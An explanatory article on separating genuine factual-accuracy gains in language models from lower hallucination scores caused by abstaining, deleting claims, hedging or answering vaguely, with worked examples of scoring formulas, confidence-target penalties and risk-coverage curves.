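# Separating genuine accuracy gains from models simply saying less

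## How saying less can raise an accuracy score

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Some of that text sounds true but is false, which is usually called hallucination. Researchers measure hallucination with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, and developers quote the scores when they release a model. The number of false statements can fall because a model has become more accurate or because it makes fewer statements overall.

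Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A filter then replaces a random half of the answers with "I don't know". On average, 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones remain. If "hallucination rate" means wrong answers divided by all questions, the filter has halved it from 40% to 20%, even though the model knows no more than before. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that random withholding lowers this rate "without improving a single decision".

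Right answers have dropped from 60% to 30% of all questions, while 60% of the answers still given are right, just as before. So the same filter looks like a large improvement, a large loss or no change, depending on which ratio is used.

### The basic terms

A *claim* is one checkable statement in an output, such as a date, an event or the presence of a dog in a photograph. *Precision* is the share of stated claims that are correct, and *recall* is the share of relevant true facts that the output includes. If a biography makes ten claims, nine of them true, about a person for whom thirty facts matter, its precision is 90% and its recall is 30%. Keeping only the safest claim would raise precision to 100% but lower recall to about 3%. *Informativeness* is how much a reader learns from an output, which depends on the number, specificity and importance of its claims.

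Current models differ in how complete their answers are and how often they contradict known facts. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, checked whether answers to questions about images included the essential facts and whether they contradicted anything known. Gemini 3 Pro included the essential facts in 68.4% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. GPT-5's figures were 59.9% and 64.7%. If only contradictions were counted, GPT-5 would be well ahead. When an answer had to pass both checks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46.1% and GPT-5 44.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

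*Abstention* means declining to answer a question. *Hedging* means stating a claim less firmly, as in "possibly" or "I think". *Coverage* is the share of questions that a model answers. It is usually paired with *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. The random filter cut coverage from 100% to 50% and left risk at 40%.

Papers use these terms in overlapping ways. The 2024 survey *Know Your Limits* treats expressions of uncertainty as one form of abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, and its automated judge counts "I am not sure" as an abstention. Cheng and colleagues call the share of unanswered questions the "hedging rate" and use "coverage" for the essential facts in an answer. A reply such as "I'm not sure, perhaps 1912" could therefore count as an abstention on one benchmark and as a wrong answer on another.

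*Hallucination* has competing definitions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a plausible falsehood, but notes a common alternative, output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. *Grounding* means that what a model says depends on the evidence it has, such as an image or a document. An answer can be true without being grounded. A model that reports a sink in every kitchen photograph will usually be right, even if the picture had no influence on the answer. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) reports an extreme case. Disabling one component of Liquid, a model that handles both text and images, reduced its share of "yes" answers on a test about objects in pictures from 78% to 0%. The score improved even though the model had stopped responding to the input and its open-ended replies were all empty.

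### Four ways of saying less

The sentence "Marie Curie, who grew up in Warsaw, won her second Nobel Prize in 1912" is right about Warsaw but wrong about the year, which was 1911. Even if it doesn't know the right year, a model about to write this sentence has four ways to avoid stating the wrong one outright.

A model can avoid errors by declining the question, for example by answering "I don't know when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize." Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs. Benchmark results also show partial abstention. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about a wide range of entities, sorted responses into those that matched the entity's description, those that did not, and abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had the same share of matching responses, 38.80%, but Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of its responses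 and Gemma in 58.67%. Abstentions account for nearly all of the difference, making up about 31% of Llama's responses and under 3% of Gemma's. Several models abstained even more often, including GPT-oss-20B, which declined 55.93% of the questions.

A model can raise its accuracy score by dropping claims. If it leaves out a date and writes only "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw," everything left is true, but the reader may have wanted the date. Shorter outputs have fewer places to go wrong, which also matters for CHAIR, a score for how often image captions name objects that aren't in the image.

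*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much deleting claims can raise an accuracy score. The system it describes looks up documents, writes a response, splits it into claims and scores each claim by how closely it matches the documents. It then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, which is set in advance using separate questions so that a target share of responses, such as 95%, should contain no unsupported claim. The paper tested GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. At the 95% target, 97.20% of responses contained no unsupported claim, but only 10.80% contained any claim at all. Empty responses counted as passes, which raised the pass rate to 97.20% from the 78.48% found among non-empty responses. At a looser target of 92.5%, 85.07% of non-empty responses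 passed. The lower rate at the stricter target may be noise, because each test run had 30 questions and so left only about three non-empty responses.

Filtering can still leave newer models with few answers. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), which applies similar filtering, GPT-6 Luna gave a non-empty answer to only 17.23% of one set of questions at the 95% target. The remaining answers were better, with full support for between 89% and 96% of non-empty answers across the six combinations of model and question set. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that such a filter can remove hallucinations but can never add a correct claim, so they also check whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

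Cutting text can raise a score even when the text contained no error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment on 140 answers in which two human annotators had found no hallucination. A language model cut each answer to its core using only deletions, shortening the typical answer by 66%. The share of answers that an automated judge wrongly flagged as hallucinated fell by 29.7 percentage points, a drop of more than half.

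A model can also raise its accuracy score by giving a coarser answer. It might write "Marie Curie, who grew up in Warsaw, won her second Nobel Prize in the early twentieth century" instead of naming the year. This is easier to get right because it rules out so little. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would have been correct, and a blind guess at the season is right about one time in four, compared with one in 365 for the day. A benchmark that requires the day gives no credit for the season, while one that only checks for false claims scores "autumn" the same as the exact date.

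**Hedging** changes the output to "Marie Curie, who grew up in Warsaw, possibly won her second Nobel Prize in 1912." The wrong year is still there, but it is stated less confidently. Whether this lowers the hallucination count depends on how hallucination is defined. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose using the word only for confident errors, so that a suitably hedged error becomes a hypothesis for the reader to check. They recognize the loophole this creates and insist that hedges must track the model's actual uncertainty about each answer. A model that attached "I am 60% sure" to all 100 answers in the opening example would be correct about its overall success rate, but a reader would not know which 40 to doubt.

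### Two real gains

A system can genuinely improve by producing more right answers or by getting better at choosing which answers to withhold. The 100-question example can show both improvements alongside the random filter, with the same number of wrong answers in each case.

| Change | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Half withheld at random | 30 | 20 | 50 |
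| More right answers | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Better choice of what to withhold | 60 | 20 | 20 |

The last three rows have the same number of wrong answers, so that column alone is not enough to tell them apart. The model has learned something in the third row. In the bottom row it has learned no new facts, but the system has withheld 20 of the 40 errors and nothing else. No real system selects errors that precisely. A perfect selector that had to withhold 50 answers, as many as the random filter, would leave 50 right and none wrong, so there is a wide range between random and perfect selection.

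Zhang and colleagues show that when two systems built on the same model answer the same share of questions, one can have a lower error rate only by generating fewer wrong answers or by withholding the wrong ones more accurately. Yona and colleagues similarly distinguish what a model knows from how well it recognises the limits of its knowledge. They argue that most progress so far on factual questions answered without outside tools has come from models knowing more.

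Published percentages do not always show which kind of gain a model made. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered only 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong. The newer model did much better than that, so abstaining more often does not by itself explain the result. Because these are different models, the newer one may have known more, or it may have been better at spotting its own likely errors. The three percentages reported for each model are not enough to tell which.

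A comparison within one model is cleaner. In Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained when they judged that their two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left about 50% right and 20% wrong. The check gave the model no new facts, so nearly all of that advantage over chance must come from choosing better which answers to withhold.

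### What the difference means in use

For a user, the random filter is close to worthless. Half the questions go unanswered, and any answer given still has a 40% chance of being wrong. Under the better choice in the table, that chance falls to 25%, so the fact that the model answered is some evidence that the answer is right. Even a filter that chooses well discards correct answers, though. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a confidence signal about as good as those published methods achieve. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. With a signal at the top of the published range, the loss was still about 28%.

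Developers need to tell accuracy gains from added caution to decide what to work on next and whether they have an improvement to announce. If a new training method has only made the model more cautious, a stricter confidence threshold on the old model might have done the same with almost no effort. Yona and colleagues complain that claims of reduced hallucination often reflect only this kind of caution. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and underrate a model that answers less often, because many leaderboards rank models by the share of all questions they answer correctly. On the closed-book questions in the FACTS suite, OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-5 on that measure, 57.0% to 55.7%. But GPT-5 left 13.3% of the questions unanswered, against 1.9% for o3, and got 64.3% of its attempted answers right, against 58.2%. The agreement check that worked so well for Gemini 3 Pro lowered the share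 of right answers for all four models that Kalai and colleagues tested, so a team judged on that number would have a reason to leave the check out.

Saying less can still help users. OpenAI ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, so by that ranking withholding a likely error is an improvement. The size of the improvement depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model in the opening example produces 60 units of benefit and 120 of harm when it answers everything, a net loss of 60. The random filter cuts that loss to 30, and answering nothing would cut it to zero. Saying less is better for that user, even though the model's answers are no more accurate than before.

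## Scoring short answers when a model may decline

SimpleQA, the test on which OpenAI compared o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, contains 4,326 short factual questions. A grading model marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible with as few wrong answers as possible. Those aims conflict when a model is unsure. Among the first models OpenAI tested, o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason for longer before replying, left more questions unattempted than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggested that the extra reasoning may help a model recognise what it doesn't know.

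Combining these three grades into a single score requires assigning a value to declining. That value varies widely between scores, so the same replies can look good on one and terrible on another.

### Six formulas

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and a the number of abstentions. The table applies six common formulas to the 100-question example, in which a model starts with 60 correct answers and 40 incorrect ones. Higher scores are better except in the two rows that count incorrect answers.

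| Score | Formula | All answered (60 right, 40 wrong) | Half withheld at random (30, 20) | More right answers (80, 20) | Better choice of what to withhold (60, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | c/(c+i+a) | 60% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | c/(c+i) | 60% | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong answers over all questions | i/(c+i+a) | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
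| Wrong answers over non-correct replies | i/(i+a) | 100% | 29% | 100% | 50% |
| Net score | 100(c−i)/(c+i+a) | 20 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| F-score | 2c/(2c+2i+a) | 60% | 40% | 80% | 67% |

Accuracy over all questions scores both abstentions and wrong answers as zero. The share of all questions answered wrongly treats an abstention like a correct answer, so a model that always declines gets a perfect score of 0%.

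Accuracy on attempted questions excludes abstentions. Its advantage is that withholding answers at random doesn't change it, but a model could reach 100% by answering one easy question and declining the other 99. If the model answers nothing, the formula divides zero by zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes this gap in the equivalent error rate and reports coverage alongside it.

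AA-Omniscience, a benchmark discussed below, defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of non-correct replies that are wrong answers rather than abstentions. Abstentions count in the denominator but not the numerator, so the random filter lowers the rate from 100% to 29%. The model that learned 20 more answers stays at 100% because it still never declines.

This rate can even get worse as a model improves. If the version with 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 withheld learns the answers to 15 of the questions it used to decline, it will have 75 right, 20 wrong and 5 withheld. Its rate rises from 50% (20 of 40) to 80% (20 of 25), even though it makes no new errors.

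The net score gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for an abstention, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. In the table, the net score puts the four versions in a sensible order, with the random filter last, but that order depends on the model's starting score. Random withholding moves a net score towards zero, whether it starts positive or negative. If the model had begun with 40 right and 60 wrong, its net score would have been −20. Withholding half the answers at random would have raised it to −10, and withholding all of them would have raised it to 0.

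The F-score, which researchers often report for SimpleQA, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracy figures in the table. An abstention adds one to its denominator, while a wrong answer adds two. Random withholding always lowers the F-score, so it avoids the net score's problem. But it still rewards a lot of guessing, because an extra answer raises it on average whenever the answer's chance of being right exceeds half the current score. A model with an F-score of 60% gains from any guess that is more than 30% likely to be right, and the threshold is even lower for a model with a lower score.

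### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most headline results use accuracy over all questions. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that this choice helps hallucination persist, because declining earns nothing while a guess has some chance of earning a point. They show that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never a model's best move, whatever it believes about the right answer. If model A declines whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, and model B is the same except that it guesses instead of declining, B will score higher than A on accuracy.

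Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the incentive also affects the models people use. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but admitting ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh all the benchmarks that reward guessing, and that the main benchmarks have to change.

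Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. They point out that accuracy slightly favours the older o4-mini over gpt-5-thinking-mini, at 24% to 22%, even though o4-mini makes far more errors. The newer model wins on each of the other five formulas, usually by a lot. Its accuracy on attempted questions is 46% against 24%, and its net score is −4 against −51. It scores higher overall once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a twenty-fifth of the credit for a right one.

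The same figures show a weakness in the net score. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered only about 8 in every 100 questions, it would have had roughly 2 right and 6 wrong, for a net score of −4. gpt-5-thinking-mini got the same net score with 22 right.

Accuracy also depends on how willing a model is to answer. In a later experiment, Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions with no further instructions, and it got 37% right. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it got 46% right. The model was the same in both runs, so the nine extra percentage points came from answers it would otherwise have withheld.

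The SimpleQA figures show that a developer who chose between these two models on accuracy would choose the one with nearly three times as many errors. Neither these figures nor the 2025 paper's argument about incentives proves that accuracy benchmarks caused today's models to guess. A direct test would have to train otherwise identical models towards different scores.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models answer without search or other tools, and the prompt tells them to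 answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong.

A grading model sorts the replies into four groups, adding "partially correct" to the usual three. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "28.0" is incorrect, while "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough. A partially correct answer counts the same as an abstention, so it adds nothing to the net score and lowers the hallucination rate.

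The test was so hard for the models of the time that only three of the 36 scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would therefore have ranked fourth. They consider this rare in practice, since the most reluctant model still attempted 42% of the questions and the next most reluctant 65%. But any model with a negative net score would have raised it by withholding some answers at random.

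Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model: the net score, accuracy over all questions and the hallucination rate. Any two of them determine the third. Write A for accuracy and H for the hallucination rate, both as fractions. The share of replies that are not correct is 1 − A, and a fraction H of those are wrong, so wrong answers make up H(1 − A) of all questions. Then

net score/100 = A − H(1 − A).

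At the 2025 launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, for a net score of about −6. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered more than twice as many questions correctly (39%), but its hallucination rate of 81% brought its net score down to about −10.

The current version, v1.1, is smaller, with 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models had memorised the public ones.

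On 1 November 2026, a different model led each measure on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, against 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

Rearranging the identity gives A = (net score/100 + H)/(1 + H), so Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was about 59%. The same identity gives Claude Fable 5.1 a hallucination rate of about 69%, give or take four points because the published figures are rounded. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 right and about 22 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 right and fewer than 5 wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore better if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good; otherwise, Gemini 4 Carbon is better.

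Gemini 4 Argon's 4% alone is weak evidence of how much the model knows. Its net score was outside the top two, so it was no higher than 46. The model therefore got at most about 49% of the questions right, at least nine points less than Gemini 4 Carbon.

A more extreme case appeared on the older question set. On 16 September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%, while the next model had 12%. Since its net score was not among the top three, it can't have got more than about 44% of the questions right. The true figure was probably much lower, because MiniCPM5-1B has only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned), and small models tend to know fewer facts. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have had an even lower hallucination rate, 0%.

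The choice of formula also affects a model's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. In the 100-question example, the model that answers everything would get 6.0 index points for accuracy and none for its hallucination rate. Withholding answers at random would give it 3.0 points for accuracy and 3.6 for its hallucination rate, raising its total from 6.0 to 6.6.

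### Partial credit for declining

*KGHaluBench* gives partial credit for declining to answer. Each question asks for a short description of a person, place or thing that includes three specific facts. A response that describes the wrong sort of entity scores 0, an abstention scores 1, and any other response scores one point for each of the three facts it gets right. Declining is therefore the better choice for a model that expects to get less than one fact right. A model that always declined would get a third of the available points. Six of the 25 models in the paper scored below 33% on its main accuracy measure, which also adjusts for the difficulty of the questions.

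The gap in hallucination rate between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the pair with equal shares of matching responses, depends heavily on the denominator, even when the replies are the same. As a share of all responses, their rates were 30.00% and 58.67%, a gap of 29 points. The benchmark's own rate leaves out abstentions, which gives 43.64% and 60.21%, a gap of 17 points. Dividing by all non-matching responses, as AA-Omniscience does, would give about 49% and 96%, a gap of 47 points.

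The 17-point gap is the best guide for someone reading an answer that one of these models chose to give. The comparison is still not quite fair, because Llama attempted 69% of the questions and Gemma attempted 97%, and Llama may have skipped the harder ones.

### Stating the price in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks tell the model what an error costs. The prompt states a confidence target t, such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects to score

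p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 50% makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, as in the net score. A target of 75% makes it cost 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, a slip) and a target of 90% makes it cost 9. A target of zero brings back plain accuracy, with an open invitation to guess.

The penalty changes the conclusion from the 100-question example. At a target of 75%, the version with 80 right and 20 wrong scores 80 − 60 = 20, and the version that withholds 20 errors scores 60 − 60 = 0. At a target of 90%, they score −100 and −120, so by that standard both are less useful than a model that never answers, which scores 0.

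Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the penalty in the question is new. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does well when it is high and a bold model does well when it is low, so no model is best in general unless it is always right. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can adapt and do best at every level. Kalai and colleagues also want stated penalties added to mainstream benchmarks, where developers already compete.

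In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using targets of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. Stating that a wrong answer would lose as many points as a right answer would gain was alone enough to raise GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Adding their agreement check raised GPT-5's score further, to 30. At a target of zero, the check slightly raised accuracy for all four models, whereas it had lowered accuracy when no rule was stated. This reversal is partly by design, because the zero-target prompt forbade abstaining and the check therefore picked the better of two answers instead of declining.

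The results also showed that the models were overconfident. Although they abstained more as the target rose, all four scored below zero at the 75% and 90% targets without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### Whether models follow the stated target

Smaller models may not adjust their abstention rate to the target at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the wording from Kalai and colleagues. At a 75% target, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. Raising the target from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but it lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

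Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that follows the rule and has stable beliefs should never decline a question at a low target and then answer it at a higher one. One of the 12 versions made decisions that such a model could not make on up to 40% of the questions.

The models barely used the target even when they were told the probability that their answer was correct. To test whether the problem was that they couldn't judge their own chances, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated that probability and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037.

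These are small models, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did react to the target. Still, the experiment is a reason to be careful with any result in which a new prompt makes a model decline more often. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the stated target, and which questions it answers.

The choice of grader also affects the score. On 240 of these replies, Moon's main grading model agreed with carefully checked labels 97% of the time, while a simple program that looked for matching names and set phrases such as "I abstain" agreed only 84% of the time. That is a large source of error when the score depends on telling a wrong answer from an abstention.

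### One penalty cannot suit every use

A stated target makes the grading clear, but someone still has to choose the number. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty would ideally reflect the real harm of an error, but concede that this is impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They say the net score's 50% threshold isn't right for every use, though it is arguably better than the 0% threshold of plain accuracy. They also acknowledge an important difference between their tests and ordinary use, which is that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering.

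Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to give every question its own penalty in *UtilityBench*. They collected 15,000 questions, half with a definite answer and half that a model should refuse, for example because they rest on a false premise. To set the penalties, they had language models pick, from four questions at a time, the one where a mistake would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. They turned these choices into a penalty L for each question and compared some of them with human judgments.

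The scoring rule penalizes needless refusals as well as wrong answers. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L, and refusing a question that has an answer loses 2, because the user must then look for help elsewhere. The penalty for refusing lowers the confidence a model needs before it should answer from L/(1 + L) to (L − 2)/(1 + L). If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%, and if it loses 3, from 75% to 25%. A benchmark that doesn't penalize declining can therefore require much more confidence than a user would want.

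The main score averages these points while replacing more and more of the model's replies with abstentions, then places the result on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). Models that answered more questions correctly did not always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, while the older GPT-5 answered 61%. But GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, while GPT-5 refused 80%, and their scores were 0.730 and 0.735. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered an unremarkable 62% of the answerable questions correctly, but had the highest score of the 20 models, 0.823, because it correctly refused 92% of the others.

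Extra reasoning had the same effect. With its reasoning mode on, MiMo V2.5 improved from 60% to 74% on answerable questions, but its correct refusals fell from 82% to 58% and its overall score fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

These rankings depend on choices that another user could reasonably make differently. Language models estimated most of the penalties, and Lei and colleagues chose the 2-point penalty for a needless refusal. The even split between answerable and unanswerable questions also gives a cautious model far more chances to earn points by refusing than it would have in a service where nearly every question has an answer.

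## Error rates compared at equal coverage

A comparison of two systems doesn't need a penalty for wrong answers if both answer the same share of questions. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with comparing at unequal shares using two imaginary models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% right. As a share of all questions, the first model gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives far more right ones (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

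### When to decline

*Selective prediction*, the theory of predictors that may decline a case, is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a program that sorts patterns into classes but may reject some. *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) explains that the program should reject a pattern if every class has a probability below 1 − t, where t is a threshold. No other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer patterns.

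The best value of t is the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. If an error is penalized four times as heavily as a rejection, t is 0.25, so the program should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. The 75% confidence target of Kalai and colleagues is the same rule, because under it abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 4 points less.

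Chow assumed that the program knows the true probabilities, whereas real systems have to estimate them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors.

Costs can be hard to put into numbers. Instead of minimizing expected cost, one can set a maximum risk and answer as many cases as possible within it, or set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three approaches lead to the same strategy, which is to rank cases by their expected error, answer those below a threshold and choose at random among cases exactly on it. Users who disagree about costs can therefore still want the same ranking, so researchers can compare rankings without first agreeing on a penalty.

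El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied systems that must never make an error. A system can achieve this by declining everything, so they asked how much coverage it could keep. Their strategy retains every candidate rule that fits the training examples and answers only where all those rules agree. With a finite list of candidates that includes the true rule, the share of declined cases shrinks as the training set grows. But for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary, any system that guarantees zero errors sometimes has to decline everything.

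*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the theory to modern networks. It describes a system by its coverage c, the share of questions it answers, and its risk r, the share of those answers that are wrong.

A *confidence estimator* gives each answer a score s. The system shows the answer if s is at least a threshold θ and otherwise replies "I don't know". Raising θ lowers coverage, and r(c) is the risk when θ is set to give coverage c. Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities.

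### A curve from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists its answers from most to least confident. Each row shows the coverage and risk if the model gives only that answer and those above it. The last column shows the risk at the same coverage for a perfect selector, which ranks all six right answers first.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk | Risk with a perfect selector |
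|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.84 | right | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.78 | right | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.71 | right | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 14% |
| 0.52 | right | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. Random withholding would give, on average, a flat line at 40%. The perfect selector's curve stays at zero until 60% coverage and then climbs to 40%. The model's curve lies between these two and is jagged on the left, where a single error makes up a large share of the few answers given. All three meet at full coverage, where the system withholds nothing. A curve above the flat line would mean that withholding answers by confidence score did worse than withholding them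 at random.

### Matching the coverage

Suppose the two imaginary models take a test of 10,000 questions. The first gives 500 answers, 5 of them wrong. The second gives 8,000 answers, 800 of them wrong. To match coverage, a researcher ranks the second model's answers by confidence and keeps only the top 500. If 2 of those are wrong, the second model's risk at 5% coverage is 0.4%, lower than the first model's 1%. If 20 are wrong, its risk is 4% and the first model is better.

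Two models with equal coverage may answer different questions, because the comparison also tests how well each model chooses which questions to answer. Equal coverage alone doesn't show whether a lower error rate comes from better answers or from better choices about which questions to leave unanswered.

Zhang and colleagues choose at random among answers that tie at the cut-off. They also compare methods only on questions for which every method produced a valid output. Setting the cut-off requires only the confidence scores, so a researcher can set it on the test questions without the answer key. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) calls matched coverage the only fair way to compare a method that sets its own coverage with methods that need a threshold.

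Geifman and El-Yaniv found that error rates at equal coverage can depend heavily on the choice of confidence score. They compared two scores for networks that label photographs from the large ImageNet collection. One score was the probability of the network's top label. The other measured how much that probability varied when parts of the network were switched off at random. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

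The result can change with the coverage chosen. A second model might also get six of ten questions right, but with its errors in fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth place. Its risk would be lower than that of the model in the table at 30% coverage (0% against 33%), but higher at 60% coverage (33% against 17%). Comparing systems at one coverage therefore can't show that one is better in general.

### One number for the whole curve

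The usual summary is the *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC:

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc.

In practice, AURC is the average of the risks at every coverage level, and lower is better. For the table, the average of the fourth column is 0.222, compared with 0.113 for a perfect selector and 0.400 for random withholding. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the risk to expect if someone picked the coverage at random. It remains in use, for example in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026).

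AURC depends on both how often a model answers correctly and how well its confidence scores rank its answers. A model that got 80% of its answers right but had random confidence scores would have an AURC of about 0.20. That is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.222 in the table, even though its scores are useless for deciding what to withhold. A new training method could therefore lower AURC without improving the ranking.

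*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 19 of them, so AUROC is 0.79. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC ignores how many answers are right, so a model that got one question in 100 right would have a perfect AUROC of 1 if it gave that answer its highest score.

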